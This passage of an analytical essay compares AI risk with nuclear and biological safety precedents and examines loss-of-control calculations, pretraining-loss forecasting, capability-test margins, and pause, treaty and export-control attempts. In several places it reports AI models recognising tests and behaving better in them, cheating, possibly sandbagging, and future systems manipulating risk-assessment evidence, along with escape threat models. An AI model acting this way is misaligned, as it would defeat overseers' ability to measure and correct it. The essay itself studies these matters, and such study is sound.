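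Model error also has a different effect here than it did for colliders, where the chance of an error could far exceed the tiny calculated risk. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that the oversight model is irrelevant, and assume that the true risk is zero if it is. The remaining 10% still leaves a 9% chance of losing control, if the other conditions hold. For comparison, the paper cites an American safety goal for nuclear reactors of less than one damaged core in 10,000 years of operation. The calculation is too crude to show that AI developers would fail such a standard, but they would need a much better calculation of their own to claim that they meet it.

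### The argument from Chicago Pile-1

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in a 2025 book that superhuman AI would kill everyone, use Fermi's reactor to explain what a better calculation would require. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to the book, lists precautions that the reactor lacked, including a containment building, inspectors and a thick rulebook. High school dropouts stacked the bricks, but nothing went wrong, because Fermi knew in advance how a chain reaction grows and stopped well short of the point where prompt neutrons alone could sustain it.

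Without that knowledge, experience would have misled the builders, because every smaller heap of bricks had been harmless. Inspectors would not have helped much if nobody could tell them what to inspect. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a sceptic who sees no reason to stop adding bricks while scientists still disagree about where the danger starts. They reply that the disagreement is a reason to stop, because it shows that nobody understands the process yet. They think people are "very, very far" from modelling AI even a fraction as well as Fermi understood chain reactions.

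They concede that Fermi might have been wrong. Some unknown effect, like the lithium-7 reaction at Castle Bravo, could have appeared as the neutron count rose 16,000-fold, in which case part of Chicago might now be an exclusion zone. They don't condemn the experiment, partly because it could not have wiped out humanity.

The history of the pile supports a slightly weaker version of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. Fermi's group had the right equation but inaccurate numbers to put into it, and they made up for the error by taking daily measurements. AI developers might therefore manage with less understanding than Yudkowsky and Soares demand, but they would need to know what to measure and how the readings would change near the danger point, and at present they know neither.

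### Does AI have a danger point at all?

The closest thing AI has to criticality may be AI that improves AI, though some people doubt that there is any real equivalent. If each advance speeds up the next by enough, progress could sustain itself, much as a chain reaction does above k = 1. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported on how far this had gone at Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

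The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist reads the record differently. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, points out that progress in OpenAI's models also sped up about twofold in 2024, when agents were not yet good enough to explain it. Anthropic's sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. Progress at each company looks roughly like a straight line before and after its speedup. The two companies may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good answers, at different times. A self-feeding process should keep accelerating, so a single speedup at each company is some evidence against one. The record since Anthropic's speedup is short, though, and a chain reaction just above critical also looks almost flat at first.

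The absence of a threshold would not make AI safe. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) describes a mathematical model of AI that does research on itself. Its equivalent of k compares the gains from extra research effort with how fast new discoveries get harder. Above the threshold, capability grows without limit in a finite time. In one example, developers avoid this by moving more and more of the AI's labour into oversight research, with the share reaching nine-tenths by the time capability has grown a hundredfold.

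Oversight still falls behind capability, because the example assumes that discoveries about oversight get harder quickly. Oversight grows roughly as the square root of capability, so when capability rises a hundredfold, oversight rises only about tenfold. The numbers are invented, and the ratio of oversight to capability is only a rough stand-in for safety. But the example shows that a gradual process can also become dangerous, and that such a process would offer no obvious point at which to stop.

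Another reply is that developers can go in small steps, as Fermi's group did when withdrawing the last control rod, by testing a model at intervals during training and again before release. This works only if the steps are small compared with the distance to danger and the readings reflect the true state of the system.

Measuring how AI models behave is already a problem. METR's *Notes* page describes a November 2026 study of 19 tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and 36 tests of capability. Recent models can increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because a test environment looks fake or a temptation looks planted. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. Nuclear physicists did not have this problem, because counting neutrons did not give the neutrons a reason to behave differently.

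### What AI has in place of each nuclear ingredient

The earlier safety calculations drew on four kinds of support, though no single case had all of them.

| Ingredient | In the nuclear and collider cases | For AI |
|---|---|---|
| Governing theory | Laws of physics, with measured cross sections | Scaling laws fitted to past training runs |
| Measured sign of danger | k, inferred from neutron counts | Test scores and pretraining loss, with no known danger level |
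| Similar cases for validation | Thousands of assemblies that became critical | Earlier, less capable models |
| Natural experiment | Cosmic rays and old stars | None known |

Scaling laws describe how a model's errors shrink as developers add computing power and data. They help developers plan but do not explain how particular abilities arise. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist writes that modern AI methods mostly harness the results of one "much simpler and less interpretable process", which is training a model to predict a very large body of data.

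Scaling curves also depend on human choices. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared small models trained on combinations of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Unlike a nuclear cross section, which is the same in every laboratory, a company's scaling curve can change when it buys or cleans a different collection of text.

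Nuclear engineers can check their calculations against experiments that reached the danger point under control. AI developers have only minor accidents to check against. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) mentions one, a breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July 2026 during a test of hacking ability. Such incidents can reveal how controls fail, but not how close a model was to escaping control altogether, because there is no known case of such an escape to compare them with.

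AI also has no equivalent of the white dwarfs, whose survival is evidence even if the theory of black holes is wrong. No known natural process has repeatedly produced minds far more capable than people and left survivors to study the outcome.

### A regular trend that changed

Pretraining loss is the best test so far of how well AI developers can extrapolate. It measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training:

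loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

A token is a word or part of a word. Loss, which researchers also call log-perplexity, would be about 0.69 for a model that gave every correct token a probability of 50%, and zero for a perfect predictor. OpenAI's figures, as reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models.

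For years, loss seemed about as predictable as anything in AI. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recalls that larger training runs brought such consistent gains that people began to call them laws. In late 2024, headlines announced that scaling was dead. In January 2025, Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* warned that pretraining "may be hitting a wall" and that legislation built around it could miss other routes to more capable models.

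The warning looked right for about a year. Then, in November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR's analysis of these data, fitted two straight lines to them. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

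OpenAI says that its models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and it expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Anyone relying on the old trend line for a safety margin would have expected the drop from 0.76 to 0.70 to take almost three years, but at the new rate it would take less than five months.

Observers disagree about the cause. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that METR should have considered the mundane explanation that OpenAI, after struggling to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, worries that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of data.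 The figures also may not correct for a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens.

A forecast made in January 2026 would have been wrong under any of these explanations. If gw is right, the scaling laws may have held, since they relate loss to computing power and data, not to dates. But a forecaster would also have needed to know when OpenAI would solve its engineering problems. If Ord is right, the problem is the measuring instrument. American nuclear regulators only let analysts extend a trend by less than 10% beyond the tested range, even though the physics in their field stays the same.

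Other measures of AI progress have changed pace too. METR also estimates the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a person would need. *METR Time Horizons*, an article on an update to those estimates, reports that this length had been doubling every seven months, but about every three and a half months among recent models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three of its four measures. On the fourth, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code, a single straight line fitted best, so anyone using that measure alone would have seen no speed-up.

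### Why predicting loss would not predict danger

Even a perfect forecast of loss would omit most of the information needed to calculate a safety margin. Loss is an average over a huge number of predictions, so a dangerous new skill may barely change it. Suppose one token in 10,000 of the test text requires expertise in attacking power grids, and a new model raises the probability it assigns to those tokens from 1% to 90%. The loss falls by only 0.00045, about as much as it fell in a week for OpenAI's models at the old rate. OpenAI's test sample consists of its own code, which may not mention power grids at all.

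People have so far linked levels of loss to abilities only after seeing what the models could do. Yudkowsky wrote in response to OpenAI's graph that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear where. Pachocki did forecast "transformative capabilities" for the range from 0.70 to 0.68, but that phrase is too vague for a developer to know which safeguards to prepare. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki himself lists detachment from practical tests among the measure's weaknesses.

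Loss also does not reflect changes made to a model after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, accepts in his response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports his comparison of OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so an alarm based on loss would have gone off for GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

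*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) makes the same comparison between GPT-4o and o3 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that further reinforcement learning could turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a dangerous ability could arrive with no change in loss.

Developers could also manipulate the number. Kaplan argues that a developer could change its training so that loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It might be very capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text containing that letter. An auditor would easily spot that trick but would probably miss some subtler ones.

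A capable model is dangerous only if someone misuses it or it acts against its users' wishes. Loss measures how well a model predicts text, including text about fraud and sabotage, but not whether the model will commit either. A physicist can predict from k, the neutron multiplication factor, how neutrons will multiply, but nobody can predict from a model's loss what it will do with access to a company's computers. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which it trains models, contributed to some recent incidents.

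### Leaving room for error in capability tests

Developers can still try to leave a margin, by acting when a model reaches a capability well below the one they fear or by asking whether a test result would also hold for the next model. METR tried the second approach with OpenAI's GPT-5. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an assessment of how much risk of catastrophic loss of control the model, "or near-future models", posed.

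METR also looked for reasons its results might be too favourable. It used AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning, concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and found many cases of cheating. OpenAI answered a checklist of questions meant to show whether the test results were misleading. These checks serve much the same purpose as testing a nuclear computer program against experiments, but they depend on the company answering truthfully and the model writing down its real reasoning. METR said that extending the approach to rapidly improving models would take considerable work.

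A margin of this kind is a length of time, so it shrinks when progress speeds up. Suppose a developer decides that a result is good for six months at the old rate of progress. If capabilities now advance twice as fast, the result is good for only three months. Over METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times, it is good for about two to four and a half months. Nuclear plants do not have this difficulty, because a tank with a k of 0.92 will still be at 0.92 next year if nobody changes it.

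The measurements are also getting less certain. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest review of abilities relevant to AI research, describes these abilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure". Measurement errors can make AI look more capable than it is. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

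A nuclear analyst would measure a consistent gap like this and call it a bias. That is harder here because, according to Naam, the gap is growing. Success on ordinary office work is also an uncertain guide to rare and dangerous tasks, so an error on the cautious side may not carry over to them. An attacker can also try many times and needs only one success.

A sudden jump in abilities would be the hardest thing for these tests to catch. dprkay sees a substantial jump with the arrival of Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by a moderate acceleration, in redrawn versions of METR's chart of the company's progress. METR rejects a jump as the whole explanation in its assessment, and the public data are too sparse to settle this. If dprkay is right, an accurate test of the last model before Mythos could still have given little warning of the next one. More careful testing might not have helped,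 because the older model may not have had the new abilities.

Nuclear regulators can justify their minimum margin by the size of past errors. AI forecasters have begun to build a similar record, but their errors include a sevenfold change in the rate at which loss falls and a 41-fold gap in task length. A margin large enough to cover such errors might well rule out models that companies already sell.

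## How do attempts to halt advanced AI compare with the earlier halts?

People who want to halt advanced AI have to argue for it without a calculated danger level. Since 2023 they have tried an open letter, a call for prohibition, a bill in Congress and a draft treaty, and some developers have promised to pause on their own. None of these efforts is known to have stopped a company from training a model. The US government did force one company to withdraw two models in June 2026, but customers had them back after 19 days.

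### The six-month letter

On 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The institute asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted governments to impose a pause if the laboratories could not quickly agree on one that outsiders could verify. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules strict enough to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

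The Future of Life Institute's open letter set a minimum length for the pause but no test for deciding when the rules were good enough. It also did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". The institute's staff suggested in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the amount of computation in a training run could serve as the measure. They also conceded that the wider reforms they wanted would take longer than six months.

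More than 31,000 people signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause, and no major developer paused. This is weaker evidence against pauses than it seems, because many of the signers did not expect one. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories and heard back from 37, almost none of whom had signed with much hope of a pause. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". Others wanted to alert regulators or give companies an excuse to be cautious.

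### Promises to pause

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in its own rules in September 2023 to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

The original policy also included a sixfold margin between the models Anthropic had tested and the capability it feared. Anthropic removed the number in October 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in its change log that the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large the margin should be. American nuclear regulators have the same difficulty setting a margin for undiscovered errors, but they keep an admittedly arbitrary one.

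In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. The first was that its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still unclear, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. The second reason was that governments had been slow to act, and the third was that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral promises made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

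The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. If it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its close competitors can make such a case, it will wait until its own safeguards match theirs. The first delay can therefore end because a rival has caught up, even if the danger is unchanged. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but this does not commit it to pausing.

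Anthropic could have kept the old wording and defined the later safeguards so loosely that it would always comply, and it deserves some credit for not doing so. But it changed its condition before it had to act on it, whereas the influenza researchers of 2012 waited until they judged that their conditions had been met.

### From a pause to a prohibition

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute made a stronger demand by calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The prohibition would last until development had strong public support and there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably.

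In Asia Times, one signer described the statement as a call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause sought in 2023. Another, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Russell and lists other signers, including the physicist Frank Wilczek, who helped review RHIC's safety in 1999. More than 134,000 people have now signed.

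The two conditions closely resemble those of the 2015 summit on gene editing, which also asked for safety and broad consensus, and they are just as hard to measure. The institute did publish a poll in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark restated this result as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which seems to count everyone outside that 5% as an opponent.

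In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason magazine objected in a November headline that the bill would criminalise today's AI. Critics have made much the same complaint about broad gain-of-function rules. The bill has not become law. In November Casar named a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI as a priority for the next Congress.

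### Nineteen days without two models

On 12 June 2026, the US government used a much older tool, export controls. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models. The order covered transfers to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to cut off all customers to be sure of complying.

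Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get round Fable's safeguards. It had seen evidence only of a narrow method, which involved asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said other public models could find the same flaws. Anthropic argued that applying the government's standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and outsiders could not easily check it because the government had not disclosed the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes.

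The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a "fragile truce". Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributes the decision to safeguards that Anthropic had added, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Other developers therefore could not have learned from the episode how to avoid the same treatment.

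The government has since made such interventions more routine but not much clearer. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under administration pressure, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for such models in August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In October, Conner was still asking which models the framework covered (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

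The June order shows that a government can cut off users' access to a leading model within hours. This was possible because customers used the models through Anthropic and had no copies of their own. The order restricted access but did not require Anthropic to stop training the next model. The earlier halts on biological research instead stopped experiments before there was a product to withdraw.

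### What a treaty would have to control

The most detailed plan for stopping development comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California whose researchers think superintelligence would probably kill everyone if developers built it with anything like present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit how much computation anyone may use to train a model.

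Scher and colleagues would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. They admit that nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would need, so they deliberately set the upper limit low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so nobody could train a new model on that scale, though people could keep using existing ones.

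Inspectors would enforce the limit by monitoring the specialised chips that large training runs require. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, power consumption, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need roughly two years to reach the banned level but only about a week to reach the level that requires approval, so small secret runs would remain possible.

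Monitoring chips would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be trained legally in a little over four years. After ten years, a legal training run could match one that now takes almost 6 × 10²⁸ operations. The treaty would therefore also ban research that advances general AI or makes monitoring harder, with exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars. Governments would check compliance partly by interviewing the people with the relevant skills, who probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands.

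The halt might last for decades. Possible conditions for ending it include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under international monitoring. Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not want such a treaty yet and that tracking chips and researchers could help authoritarian governments. But they think the present race is worse, since it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. Only readers who already expect superintelligence fairly soon will find that reply persuasive.

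The plan may also be running out of time. Its designers wanted to stop before AI could automate AI research, because controlling the use of such a system would take much more intrusive measures than controlling its training. METR has found that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic.

| Attempt | Work covered | Who decides | What would end it | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
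| Open letter, 2023 | Training models more powerful than GPT-4 | Laboratories, or governments if they refuse | At least six months, and shared safety rules | No pause |
| Anthropic's promise, 2023–26 | Its own models | Anthropic | Adequate safeguards | Replaced by conditional promises |
| Public statement, 2025 | Superintelligence | Not specified | Scientific consensus and public support | No prohibition |
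| Proposed treaty, 2025 | Large training runs and some research | US, China and other members | A proven science of alignment, among other things | Not adopted |
| Commerce Department order, 2026 | Foreign access to two models | US government | Not made public | Access restored after 19 days |

### Where the comparison holds

Some of the harm from AI could be as hard to undo as the release of a mirror bacterium. A model's weights are a computer file, and a developer that publishes them cannot get every copy back. If a system escaped human control, people might have no second chance to correct it. A serious objection is that many AI systems are easy to switch off, as the June order showed, so the comparison applies only to particular models and uses.

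Insiders have also warned about advanced AI, as they did about recombinant DNA and mirror life. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the researchers whose work made modern AI possible, signed the 2025 statement. But Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, were running the experiments it covered, so by signing they agreed to halt their own work. Most signers of the AI statements could not stop a training run at a leading company.

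Like the earlier halts, the AI proposals would leave most other work running. The 2023 letter concerned a handful of companies, and the 2025 statement concerns a kind of system that does not yet exist. The treaty is much broader. Unlike the halt on heritable editing, it would have to restrict research as well as computation, because better methods would make its limit on computation ineffective.

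### Where it breaks down

Rivalry is the most obvious difference. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* contrasts the academic biologists of the 1970s, who often collaborated, with private AI companies that guard their methods. It notes that Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter and then started an AI company. The contrast is fair but slightly overstated, since the biologists also had commercial interests. Stanford was seeking a patent on recombinant DNA before the Asilomar conference met. But the biologists did not yet have large businesses that depended on the next experiment, and they had no reason to think that a seven-month delay would decide a contest between great powers.

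AI models also have far more users. Anthropic said the model it withdrew in June was available to hundreds of millions of people. The 1974 pause interrupted work only in laboratories, but a halt that reached existing AI products would immediately interrupt the work of people who use them. This is a strong practical reason to aim a halt at training and leave existing models in use, as the 2023 letter and the proposed treaty do.

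Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin could check their mice for infection without allowing for deliberate concealment, because a pathogen can evolve but does not plan around the people studying it. An AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and it can also help produce the evidence about itself. Anthropic expects that future AI systems may do much of the research behind its risk assessments, and warns that they might be able to manipulate the results.

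Biologists disagreed about the danger of recombinant DNA, but most accepted that certain experiments, such as the mouse tests, would be informative. AI has no agreed experiment of this kind. Even if researchers built up a record of solving alignment problems in today's models, as the treaty would require, a sceptic could still ask whether the solutions would work on a much more capable one. Researchers could answer that fully only by building and testing the more capable model. The halt on mirror life has the same difficulty, but there is far more money to be made from advanced AI.

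### Borrowed history

The Future of Life Institute encouraged the comparison with biology. Its staff cited the 1975 Asilomar conference as proof that scientists had halted research before, and a footnote to the letter names human cloning, human germline modification, gain-of-function research and eugenics as technologies on which society has "hit pause". The list is weak support for halting AI, because by 2023 the US government had resumed funding gain-of-function research and He Jiankui had broken the halt on germline modification.

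The Harvard International Review draws a more cautious lesson from Asilomar. The biologists restricted their own research partly to keep Congress from restricting it, so the Review warns against leaving AI rules to companies with a similar motive. It recommends public oversight and "speed bumps", and questions whether a complete pause is the only solution.

The Franck Report and the Szilárd petition, whose relevance Akhil (2023) discusses in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, may be a closer match. In both, Manhattan Project scientists tried in 1945 to change how the government would use the atomic bomb. They understood the weapon and disagreed with the plan but had no power over it, and the government used the bomb anyway.

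Hatz found that scholars who study nuclear history for lessons about AI repeatedly criticise the popular idea of an international AI agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear plants. Inspectors can look for uranium, but software is easy to copy and changes quickly. States built the first bombs, while private companies lead in AI. Hiroshima made the danger of nuclear weapons clear to everyone, but there is no comparable agreement about the danger of AI. Some scholars answer that governments could monitor chips as they monitor uranium, and one thinks verification could become manageable if preparation starts early. But chips give off no radiation to detect, and monitoring them does nothing about a trained model whose weights are already public.

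Hatz also describes the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under international control. According to one scholar, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Scher and colleagues avoid this mistake by giving China equal standing with the United States. Other countries might still object that this preserves the dominance of those two, as many have objected to the treaty that lets only five states keep nuclear weapons.

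### The case against stopping

The most common objection is that rivals would carry on. The Future of Life Institute replied in 2023 that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. Scher and colleagues later estimated that the nearest Chinese company might catch up after only about six months of an American pause, so a pause of that length could have used up the whole lead. Anthropic adds that if careful developers stop, the least careful ones set the pace. These are good arguments against stopping alone, and also for a joint halt if each side can see whether the other has stopped, which is why so much of the treaty is about verification. Conditional promises such as Anthropic's could help, but if every company waits for strong evidence about the others, perhaps none will go first.

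Others worry that factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep improving their methods during a pause, so the first training run afterwards might produce a larger and less predictable jump than gradual progress would have. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, six months of better methods alone would make the same chips about 1.7 times as effective. This objection therefore applies most strongly to a short pause on large training runs. The treaty reduces the build-up by restricting research and monitoring chips, but the chips would still exist, so a government that broke the agreement could move quickly. Dismantling them would give more warning but cost much more.

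Some safety researchers say they need stronger models to study. The history since 2023 partly supports them, because researchers could not have learned from GPT-4 how later models behave when they recognise a test. Some developers also hope to use advanced AI to do alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that an AI weak enough to be safe may be unable to solve the alignment problem, while a stronger one may not be trustworthy. Neither side has shown that it is right. A pause now would leave researchers with much more capable models to study than a pause in 2023 would have, and they still have much to learn from those models.

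Whether a halt is worth the delayed benefits depends on how much it would reduce the risk. Suppose a ten-year halt cut the chance of human extinction from 10% to 5%. Counting only the roughly 8 billion people alive today, it would prevent 400 million expected deaths. To outweigh that, the delayed AI would have to save an average of 40 million lives a year over the ten years, well over half of all deaths worldwide. But if the halt cut the risk by only half a percentage point, saving 4 million lives a year would be enough, and a major medical advance might do that. People who agree about the benefits of AI can therefore disagree about a halt because they expect it to reduce the risk by different amounts. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose first building an "off switch", the means to stop, and deciding later whether to use it. This would delay few benefits,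 though a government could misuse the switch.

No catastrophe has followed the 2023 warning, so some people now see it as premature, as does the economics paper *Technology Speed Limits*. But the letter did not predict a catastrophe within a fixed time. It asked developers to wait until they had good reason to be confident, and by 2026 Anthropic could no longer make a strong case that its models posed little biological risk. Scher and colleagues argue that because nobody can predict when a dangerous ability will appear, a halt has to come before the danger is plain. If so, any halt that comes in time will look premature to somebody. But supporters could have made this argument just as well in 2023, and could make it again in 2030, so it cannot show by itself that the time to stop is now.
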